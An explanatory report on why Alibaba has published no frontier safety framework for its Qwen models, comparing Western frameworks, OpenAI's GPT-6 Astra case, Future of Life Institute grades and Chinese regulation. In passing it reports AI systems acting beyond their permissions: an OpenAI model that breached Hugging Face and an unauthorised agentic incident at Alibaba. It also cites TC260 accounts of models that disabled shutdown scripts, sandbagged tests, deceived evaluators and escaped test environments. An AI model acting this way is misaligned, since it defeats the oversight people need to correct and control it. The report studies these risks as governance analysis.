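# Why Alibaba has published no frontier safety framework for Qwen

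## What a frontier safety framework is, and who has one

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. The risks are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape human control, meaning that it acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Most leading Western developers have published a framework. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, had not, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the index twice a year to grade AI companies.

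No later framework from Alibaba is publicly known, nor is any company statement explaining why. Any explanation is therefore an outsider's inference, and judging it requires knowing what a frontier safety framework is.

### Alibaba, Qwen and the distance to the frontier

Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, began as an e-commerce company. Its cloud-computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, develops Qwen, a series of large language models whose flagship tier is called Max. The Max model of September 2025 has more than one trillion parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts during training, according to The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025). Many of the smaller Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new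 flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*. Alibaba has made artificial general intelligence its primary goal, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. It did not release the model's weights but promised to release smaller versions of the series soon. Alibaba reported that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

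There is less independent evidence, and it is somewhat less flattering. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that Arena, a site that ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers, had preliminarily ranked Qwen4-Max first among Chinese models and fifth overall, behind Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs one set of tests on models from many developers, measured Qwen4-Max's cost at $3.27 per task, about a third of its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September release of that predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, a score of 34 on an index of nine evaluations, below the median of 44 for comparable models. In August, DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* had reported a score of 58 for the same model line, behind only a handful of proprietary models and one Chinese rival, but Artificial Analysis has since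 changed the tests in its index, so the two scores do not show a decline.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose abilities are at or near the best available at the time. Qwen4-Max is near the best by its Arena ranking, though that ranking was preliminary and based on votes, which favor answers people like. None of these rankings measures dangerous capability. A model ranked fifth for everyday use could rank higher or lower at finding flaws in other people's software, and its developer can find out only by testing for that ability.

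### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has since compared the published ones. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes enough of them to show how the parts of a complete framework fit together.

A developer begins by naming the risk domains it will watch. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Several companies widen the biological domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some lists are longer than others. Meta covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. The framework requires no action on a harm that is missing from the list, however severe.

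For each domain, the developer writes a threat model, which describes a plausible path from something the model can do to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's threat models, a model enables small groups of people with low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory work reliably. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

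A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for specified safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached the higher one if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI defines its biological threshold by how much a model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline matters because a model can repeat alarming textbook material without helping anyone do more harm than they could with a library.

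Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could materially help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much access to the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. For the results to be useful, testers have to draw out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. They also have to test at the right times, which for most developers means before release and at intervals during and after training.

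If the model crosses a threshold, the required safeguards apply. Some protect the weights against theft, and these must be stronger when the likely thieves are more skilled. Others limit what users can get from the model once it is available. In stricter policies, the developer also commits to stop releasing or developing the model until adequate safeguards exist.

Someone has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees this process and recommends safeguards, but company leadership can override it. The last step is disclosure, without which outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. A developer may publish its results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. It may also bring in outside reviewers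 or notify a government.

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard, in the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before we train or release it further". A scaling policy is a framework that ties the training or release of more capable models to safeguards being in place. The name comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other companies use titles such as Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework, so the title doesn't reliably indicate what a document contains.

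Companies publish other safety material that readers can mistake for a framework. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, but doesn't commit the developer to any action if its next model turns out to be dangerous. A content filter blocks individual requests or answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) treats filters and classifiers as technical safeguards used at deployment, and discusses frameworks separately as part of how institutions manage risk. A company can promise a filter as the response in an if-then commitment, but it can also run one without saying which test result would make it hold a model back. Statements of principle, such as that AI should remain safe and under human control, are even less like a framework, because no particular finding about a model would show that the company must act.

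Alibaba's statements at the launch of Qwen4-Max show why the distinction matters. The company said it had strengthened safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybercrime and hazardous materials, and that internal testing had found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities, The Business Times reported. Both statements may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from them what result would have counted as high-risk, or what Alibaba would have done if it had found one.

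### One framework in use: OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026 OpenAI took one model, GPT-6 Astra, through nearly every step described above, and much of it in public.

The domain was cybersecurity, one of the categories that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework has two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully assist a complex and stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant. Critical means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a Critical model, given the right tools and access, finds unknown flaws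 and develops exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, the duty starts earlier, during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, because a model this capable could do damage without being released, either through theft or by its own actions.

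On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out this capability, without claiming to have shown that the model had it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done much the same in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues recorded that all three added protections because their tests could not exclude help with biological weapons. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI also paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls. Astra was still unreleased, so the pause was an application of the Critical duty.

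OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described stronger monitoring and containment across all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had by then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was tightening network access and permissions in its research systems.

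On 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold, citing further evidence and evaluations in *Path to Astra* (2026). It restricted access to the strongest cyber functions and prepared a more limited version for general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

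| Part of the framework | What it was in the Astra case |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | Cybersecurity |
| Threat model | A model attacks many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |
| Capability threshold | High, then Critical |
| Evaluation | Internal tests and expert assessments in early August, further evaluations before 1 September |
| Required safeguard | Controls on internal work during development, restricted access on release |
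| Decision-maker | OpenAI, with its Safety Advisory Group recommending safeguards |
| Disclosure | Public posts on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September |

It is harder to say how much of this conduct the framework caused. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company named both events as reasons for the changes of 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while the case was under way. OpenAI had set the thresholds itself, and it made the final judgement about its own model. Still, the published framework let outsiders compare OpenAI's conduct with what it had promised to do at Critical before it had a model at that level.

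### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. When METR first compared such policies, in August 2024, three were available.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. Alibaba is not among the twenty. Twelve of the signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published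 a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include the only Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve documents, though by no means in all of them.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
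|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
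| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updates | 12 | none |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Cohere's document has no capability thresholds or halting conditions, and deals largely with matters such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but METR still counts it. Requiring thresholds, which make if-then commitments possible, would reduce the count from twelve frameworks to nine. The usual count therefore has a fairly low bar for inclusion, and METR has not included anything Alibaba has published.

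### The count in 2026

The best available total is still twelve, as of the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues also gave "at least 12" in November 2025 and noted that the number had more than doubled within the year. The next edition of their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives the same number but counts companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

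The evidence for 2026 covers fewer companies. Of the nine developers the Future of Life Institute graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks in June, and all five were already among METR's twelve. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had none. The known changes in 2026 are therefore revisions by companies that already had a framework. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 comparison and at version 3.1 in the mid-2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sections on incident reporting and internal responsibilities.

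The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, so METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development looks out of date. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already judged many commitments too vague to check. The institute's grades for this part of its index range from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud, which has no framework, received a D-, just below the D for xAI, which has one. The institute attributes Alibaba Cloud's grade largely to the Chinese regulatory environment.

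Two of the four companies without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai, promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Alibaba made no such promise.

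## What Alibaba has published about the risks of Qwen

Alibaba has written rules for people who use Qwen, signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety, and described some safety work when it launched Qwen4-Max. None of these is a frontier safety framework, although they contain parts of one.

The Future of Life Institute's search, which ended on 3 June 2026, covered company policies, model cards and research papers. In April the institute had also e-mailed Alibaba Cloud a survey, which the company did not return. There is less evidence for the months after June, but Alibaba's governance page had no framework on it in early September, and press reports of the November launch mention none. Alibaba may have issued a framework in Chinese that foreign observers missed, but outsiders could not hold the company to it without knowing about it.

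### Rules for people who use Qwen

*Model Governance*, a page on Alibaba's corporate website, lists six principles for developing AI: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Alibaba promises to apply them throughout a model's life and lists four phases of safety work: algorithm design, model training, safety evaluation and content generation. In a copy of the page from 3 September 2026, these phases are headings with no text beneath them, including safety evaluation, where a capability threshold would belong if Alibaba had one.

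Most of the page sets rules for customers. They may not use Qwen to exploit children, collect personal or biometric data without consent, promote violence, terrorism or self-harm, defraud or impersonate people, or facilitate human trafficking. They may not use it to infer the emotions of workers or students unless the law allows it. Any company that runs a chatbot has to deal with harms like these. But the rules do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The closest they have to a rule on cyberattacks is a ban on bypassing security safeguards and an instruction not to interfere with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines. Alibaba also has no rule for a model that acts outside human direction, even though controllability is one of its principles.

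Alibaba also uses the term "high-risk" here, but in a different sense from a frontier safety framework. It means that a customer relies on Qwen where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, law or finance. Alibaba says a qualified professional must then review the output, and whoever deploys the model bears responsibility. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse, because a customer who wants to cause harm won't ask a professional to check the output.

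Alibaba enforces its rules through automated checks, human review and reports from users. Penalties range from a warning to a suspended account or legal action. The text assigns these powers to "the Qwen model", presumably a mistake for the company, and does not identify any person or committee that exercises them.

Account penalties only work on people who use Qwen through Alibaba's own services. Someone who runs an open-weight Qwen model on their own computers has no account for Alibaba to suspend, and their requests don't pass through Alibaba's moderation systems. Alibaba also cannot take the weights back after release, so the important safety decision for open-weight models comes before release, and the rules do not cover it.

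### The domestic pledge

In December 2024 Alibaba signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from China's government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance revised the pledge in 2025. Signatories promise to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support safety research.

A company can keep all the promises in Alibaba's domestic pledge without ever deciding which capability would be too dangerous to release. Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to make that decision by setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Some signatories have not done this, but outsiders can at least cite the promise, which gives them much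 more to hold a company to than Alibaba's domestic pledge does.

The reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute gave a little credit to those that had signed safety commitments but had no framework. Alibaba's commitment was presumably the domestic pledge. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

### What Alibaba claimed for Qwen4-Max

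Alibaba addressed dangerous capabilities more directly when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026. It described work on the risks of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

To address the risk of cyberattacks, Alibaba filtered the training data by the purpose of each task. It kept data for defensive tasks, such as verifying, detecting and repairing software vulnerabilities, and removed data for tasks meant to improve the model's ability to attack. The fullest account of the filter is in *阿里巴巴發布新一代AI模型Qwen4-Max 成降58%並強化安全防護*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that draws on Qwen's official WeChat account.

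To address the risk of CBRN weapons, Alibaba added safety datasets and made improvements in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data, according to Singh (2026) in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*. Developers commonly use this stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Alibaba also checked the security of the code the model wrote during training, to reduce flaws such as code injection and broken access controls. These checks protect people who use Qwen to write software, but they don't limit the model's ability to attack other people's software.

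The cyber filter is potentially the strongest of these measures, because users can sometimes get around a model's refusals, but it is much harder to extract a skill the model never learned. But attack and defence use many of the same skills. To verify a vulnerability, a security engineer often has to show that someone could exploit it, and a model that learns from this work learns part of what an attacker needs to know. A filter based on purpose therefore leaves some offensive ability in place, and Alibaba would have to test the finished model to find out how much.

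Outsiders cannot easily judge the filter by examining the data, either. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, gives Alibaba zero for disclosure of how it acquired its training data. The score is based on the technical report for Qwen3, an earlier generation, and Alibaba may have changed its practice since.

Like Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released that autumn, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

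Besides describing its safeguards, Alibaba reported the result of an internal review. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes the company's official page, where Alibaba's experts concluded that the model's cyber defence abilities had improved substantially and that its protection against offensive use had become significantly stronger. Both conclusions are comparisons, presumably with Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship Alibaba had launched in August. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published that month, noted that Alibaba had not yet released a technical report or model card for the older model. Readers therefore have no published baseline for measuring the improvement.

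The more important finding is that the experts saw no serious danger in Qwen4-Max. News outlets have reported it in three versions that differ in meaning:

- 聯合新聞網 reported that the experts had not so far found the model capable of causing large-scale cybersecurity risks.
- The Business Times, as already mentioned, reported no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities, and did not say in which domains.
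- Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, from a Vietnamese news site, reported that internal evaluations had found no evidence that the model could significantly increase users' ability to perform dangerous tasks.

Translation and paraphrase may explain some of the difference, and Alibaba may have made more than one statement, but each version would need different evidence. To show that a model cannot cause large-scale cyber risks, evaluators would have to test it against realistic, well-defended networks. To show that it doesn't significantly help users with dangerous tasks, they would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, in biology and chemistry as well as computing. Alibaba's usage rules define "high-risk", but the definition covers situations in which customers use the model, not what the model can do, so it doesn't settle what "high-risk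 capabilities" means.

The version about large-scale cyber risk is the safest to attribute to Alibaba, because it is the narrowest and comes from a report that draws directly on Qwen's own Chinese-language account. If that version is accurate, Alibaba has reported a finding about cyberattacks and has described CBRN safeguards without reporting how well they work.

### What is missing from the claims

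The table compares everything described so far with the parts of a complete framework.

| Part of a framework | What Alibaba has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, at the launch of Qwen4-Max; nothing known on loss of control or the automation of AI research | Partial |
| Threat models | None known | Missing |
| Capability thresholds | None known | Missing |
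| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A brief conclusion from an internal review | Partial |
| Safeguards | Data filtering, CBRN post-training, content moderation and account penalties | Present, but with no stated link to test results |
| Conditions for halting release or development | None known | Missing |
| Decision-maker | Internal experts reviewed the model; no known person or body with the power to stop a release | Missing |
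| Disclosure | Usage rules and launch statements; no known system card for Qwen4-Max | Partial |
| Outside review | None known | Missing |

Alibaba is strongest on safeguards, which it can build without telling anyone what they are for. It lacks the parts of a safety framework that would let an outsider check whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The press coverage does not identify any test of dangerous capabilities or give a score for one, although Alibaba gave precise figures for much else. According to Singh, it reported that Qwen4-Max outperformed its predecessor on an in-house benchmark covering 721 specialised fields and used 35% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) in high-effort reasoning mode. Alibaba also reported that, in an Alzheimer's research experiment, the model made 454 calls to software tools and 3,239 measurements while designing and refining 24 candidate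 molecules.

A number would be especially useful for that experiment, because some of the skills used to design a drug could also help someone design a poison. The experiment doesn't show that Qwen4-Max could help with this, and the CBRN training may well prevent it. But Alibaba has said very little about the danger, though it has described the beneficial use in detail.

La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* names the kind of test behind one safety result, an improvement over the previous model in generating secure code. This test measures whether the software Qwen writes has security holes, not whether Qwen can find and exploit holes in other people's software. La Opinión also reports that the safety results come from Alibaba's own tests and that nobody has verified them independently.

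Alibaba also did not say what level of danger would have stopped the release. Without one, "no evidence" is a weak assurance, because testers could report it after months of determined work or after an afternoon. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when it restricted its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability. If Alibaba releases a model whenever its experts have found no evidence of danger, it is treating uncertainty as a reason to release. The company has not published this or any other rule for releasing models, so readers have only the launch statement to go on.

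Alibaba does not name the experts. It may have good reasons for this, but it could say which department they work in, whether they are independent of the team that built the model, and whether they could have delayed the launch. The account based on Qwen's WeChat post describes them as security experts, which fits a cyber review but leaves it unclear whether anyone with a background in biology or chemistry examined the model.

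It is also unclear from press reports of the launch whether the experts reviewed the smaller open-weight models that Alibaba plans to release from the same series, or whether Alibaba will review them before release. These models will probably be less capable, but they will be easier to misuse than closed models of equal capability, since users can retrain them and remove their refusals.

Alibaba could fill most of these gaps in a page or two by stating which tasks the testers set, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, how many tasks the model completed, what result would have led the company to hold it back, and who would have made that decision. It may already have this information in internal documents. Even its short statement is more than many Chinese developers publish with their releases. Kiến Thức notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety-test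 results for only 3.6% of 857 models from leading Chinese developers.

### How the Future of Life Institute graded Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collect the evidence into grading sheets. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts then assigns each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. The reviewers judge companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall score.

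Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. That is a D-, the same overall grade it received in December 2025. It ranked sixth of nine companies, and Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

| Domain | Alibaba Cloud | Best grade in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | C- | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | D- | B- (Anthropic) |
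| Existential safety | F | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | D- | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | D | B+ (Anthropic) |

In the safety frameworks domain, the reviewers assess how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For example, they check whether it has translated its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Alibaba had no document that could have set such thresholds, but its grade in this domain still rose from an F in December 2025 to a D-.

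The Future of Life Institute gave part of the credit to Alibaba's staffing. It lists a "two-layered safety strategy" among the company's progress highlights, with one team working at the level of the Qwen models and another in Alibaba's security organisation. A company could hardly run a framework without dedicated teams, but outsiders can't tell from their existence what they test for or which would prevail if they disagreed about a release. The rise may also be partly due to a change in the index's review panel, which gained a new member for this edition. When a grade is the average of a few people's judgements, adding one generous reviewer can raise it from an F to a D-.

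Alibaba's F for risk assessment is more troubling than its D- for frameworks, because the risk assessment grade counts only the assessments a company has carried out, not what it has promised. The indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for drawing out a model's abilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies below the leading group offered "little to no substance to assess". None of the leading companies had run trials with human participants on the flagship models in the index, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

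An F here does not prove that Alibaba runs no tests. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. To reduce this problem, it surveyed companies about external testing before release, models used internally, and safety practices and teams. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. Z.ai did, but scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. Replying would therefore have given the public more information but not necessarily raised Alibaba's grade.

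Alibaba did best on current harms. The reviewers found its safety benchmark results stronger than they had expected, and they praised it for disclosing its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers. They also credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission", in which an AI system took actions nobody had authorised. The incident is a small example of the behaviour that makes people worry about losing control of AI, and Alibaba's handling of it suggests that the company can recognise such a problem and respond to it. A framework would also commit the company to what it will do before the next such incident.

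The governance grade is relevant to how far an internal review can be trusted. When a company reviews its own model and publishes only the conclusion, its employees may be the only people who could reveal that the review was inadequate. Alibaba had no published whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers cited documented retaliation against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case. That case did not concern AI safety, but it might well deter an employee from speaking up.

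The American institute took some precautions against marking Chinese companies down for not following Western habits, a bias readers could reasonably suspect. It gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain, and the panel included Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Chinese companies also received different grades on safety frameworks, with DeepSeek finishing below Alibaba and Z.ai. But the institute used the same wording for all three when it attributed their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, so we can learn little about Alibaba in particular from that remark.

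The reviewers graded Alibaba five months before the launch of Qwen4-Max, so they could not consider the data filter, the CBRN training or the expert review. These measures might have earned some credit for risk assessment, though probably not much without a named test or a score. They would not have satisfied the institute's first recommendation to Alibaba, which was to publish a full safety framework and governance structure.

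## The explanation from Chinese regulation

In a short remark, the Future of Life Institute attributed Alibaba's low grade for safety frameworks largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. There is a serious argument for this explanation.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks in 2023, when no American law set the level of danger at which they had to hold back a model, so the companies set it themselves. A Chinese company cannot offer a chatbot to the public until it has passed a state security assessment, and the state can make it wait. The state can also delay many companies at once, which a company's own framework cannot do. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, finished its rules. They released a number of major products once the rules took effect that August,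 according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

On this view, a framework from Alibaba would at best repeat what the state requires. At worst, it would commit Alibaba to a limit different from one the state might later set, which is a risk for a company that depends on the regulator's approval. The government also takes extreme risks seriously. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. If the state is already managing these risks, then its rules serve as Qwen's safety policy.

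The argument depends on Chinese rules setting a limit on what a model may be able to do. Most of them do not.

### What the state checks before a launch

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of August 2023. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch. The provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, divides these aims into 31 risk categories and gives concrete criteria for testing a model against them.

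The reason for this selection is mostly political. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and employment in a supporting role. Rules with that purpose apply to services that reach the public, and they test what those services tell people and how they treat them more than what one determined user could do with the answers. A model can give compliant answers about history and politics and still be good at finding vulnerabilities in a power company's network.

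The assessment also happens at a different time. It comes before a public launch, so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, whereas OpenAI's duties for a Critical model begin during development.

Newer official testing mostly covers the same topics. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, presumably the same ones as the national standard's. It will also include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A jailbreak test measures how easily a user can reach a dangerous ability, not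 how dangerous the ability is.

There is at least one exception, and it involved Qwen. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, reported on tests of fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and found two to be high-risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often non-professionals succeeded in generating complete attack code. A Western developer would recognise this as a dangerous-capability evaluation. But CAICT published the finding in a research report, and companies did not need a good result to launch their models.

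### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the state document closest to a frontier safety framework. TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, works on the framework under the CAC's guidance and has published a version every September since 2024. The third came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

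The committee sorts the risks of AI into three classes. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. They include more powerful cyberattacks, robots that injure people, and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) that exceed their permissions. Secondary risks are effects on society, culture and the environment, including, at the most severe, the loss of human control over AI.

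Much of this resembles OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's frameworks. The inherent risks TC260 describes include models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns in the preface that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. Alibaba's own rules for Qwen contain nothing comparable.

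Other entries differ greatly from those in Western company frameworks. TC260 counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column on a South Korean news site, also highlights illegal content that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare and damage to cultural diversity. With a list this long, regulators' priorities matter a good deal, and so far they have dealt with political content first.

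The committee also sets out principles for grading risks. A grade depends on the AI's application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and the countermeasures should match the grade. There are five grades, according to OhmyNews, and each industry will need detailed rules for applying them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that version 2.0 had already introduced grading principles in 2025, although the OhmyNews column presents the grades as new.

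If a hospital uses a Qwen model to suggest drug doses and a publisher uses the same model to summarise novels, the hospital's use should get a higher grade. Grading by scenario is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it works less well for deliberate misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack picks the scenario and doesn't report it to a regulator. An unreleased model has no public users and perhaps no scenario, so a high grade would have to be based almost entirely on its level of intelligence.

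The longest appendix sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents. As OhmyNews describes it, every agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve high-risk operations. When an agent goes out of service, its operator should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. Such controls would help against incidents like the one at Alibaba in which an AI system took unauthorised actions, but they do not limit the capabilities of the underlying model.

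Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework has separate guidance for model developers, application builders, operators and users. Companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网.

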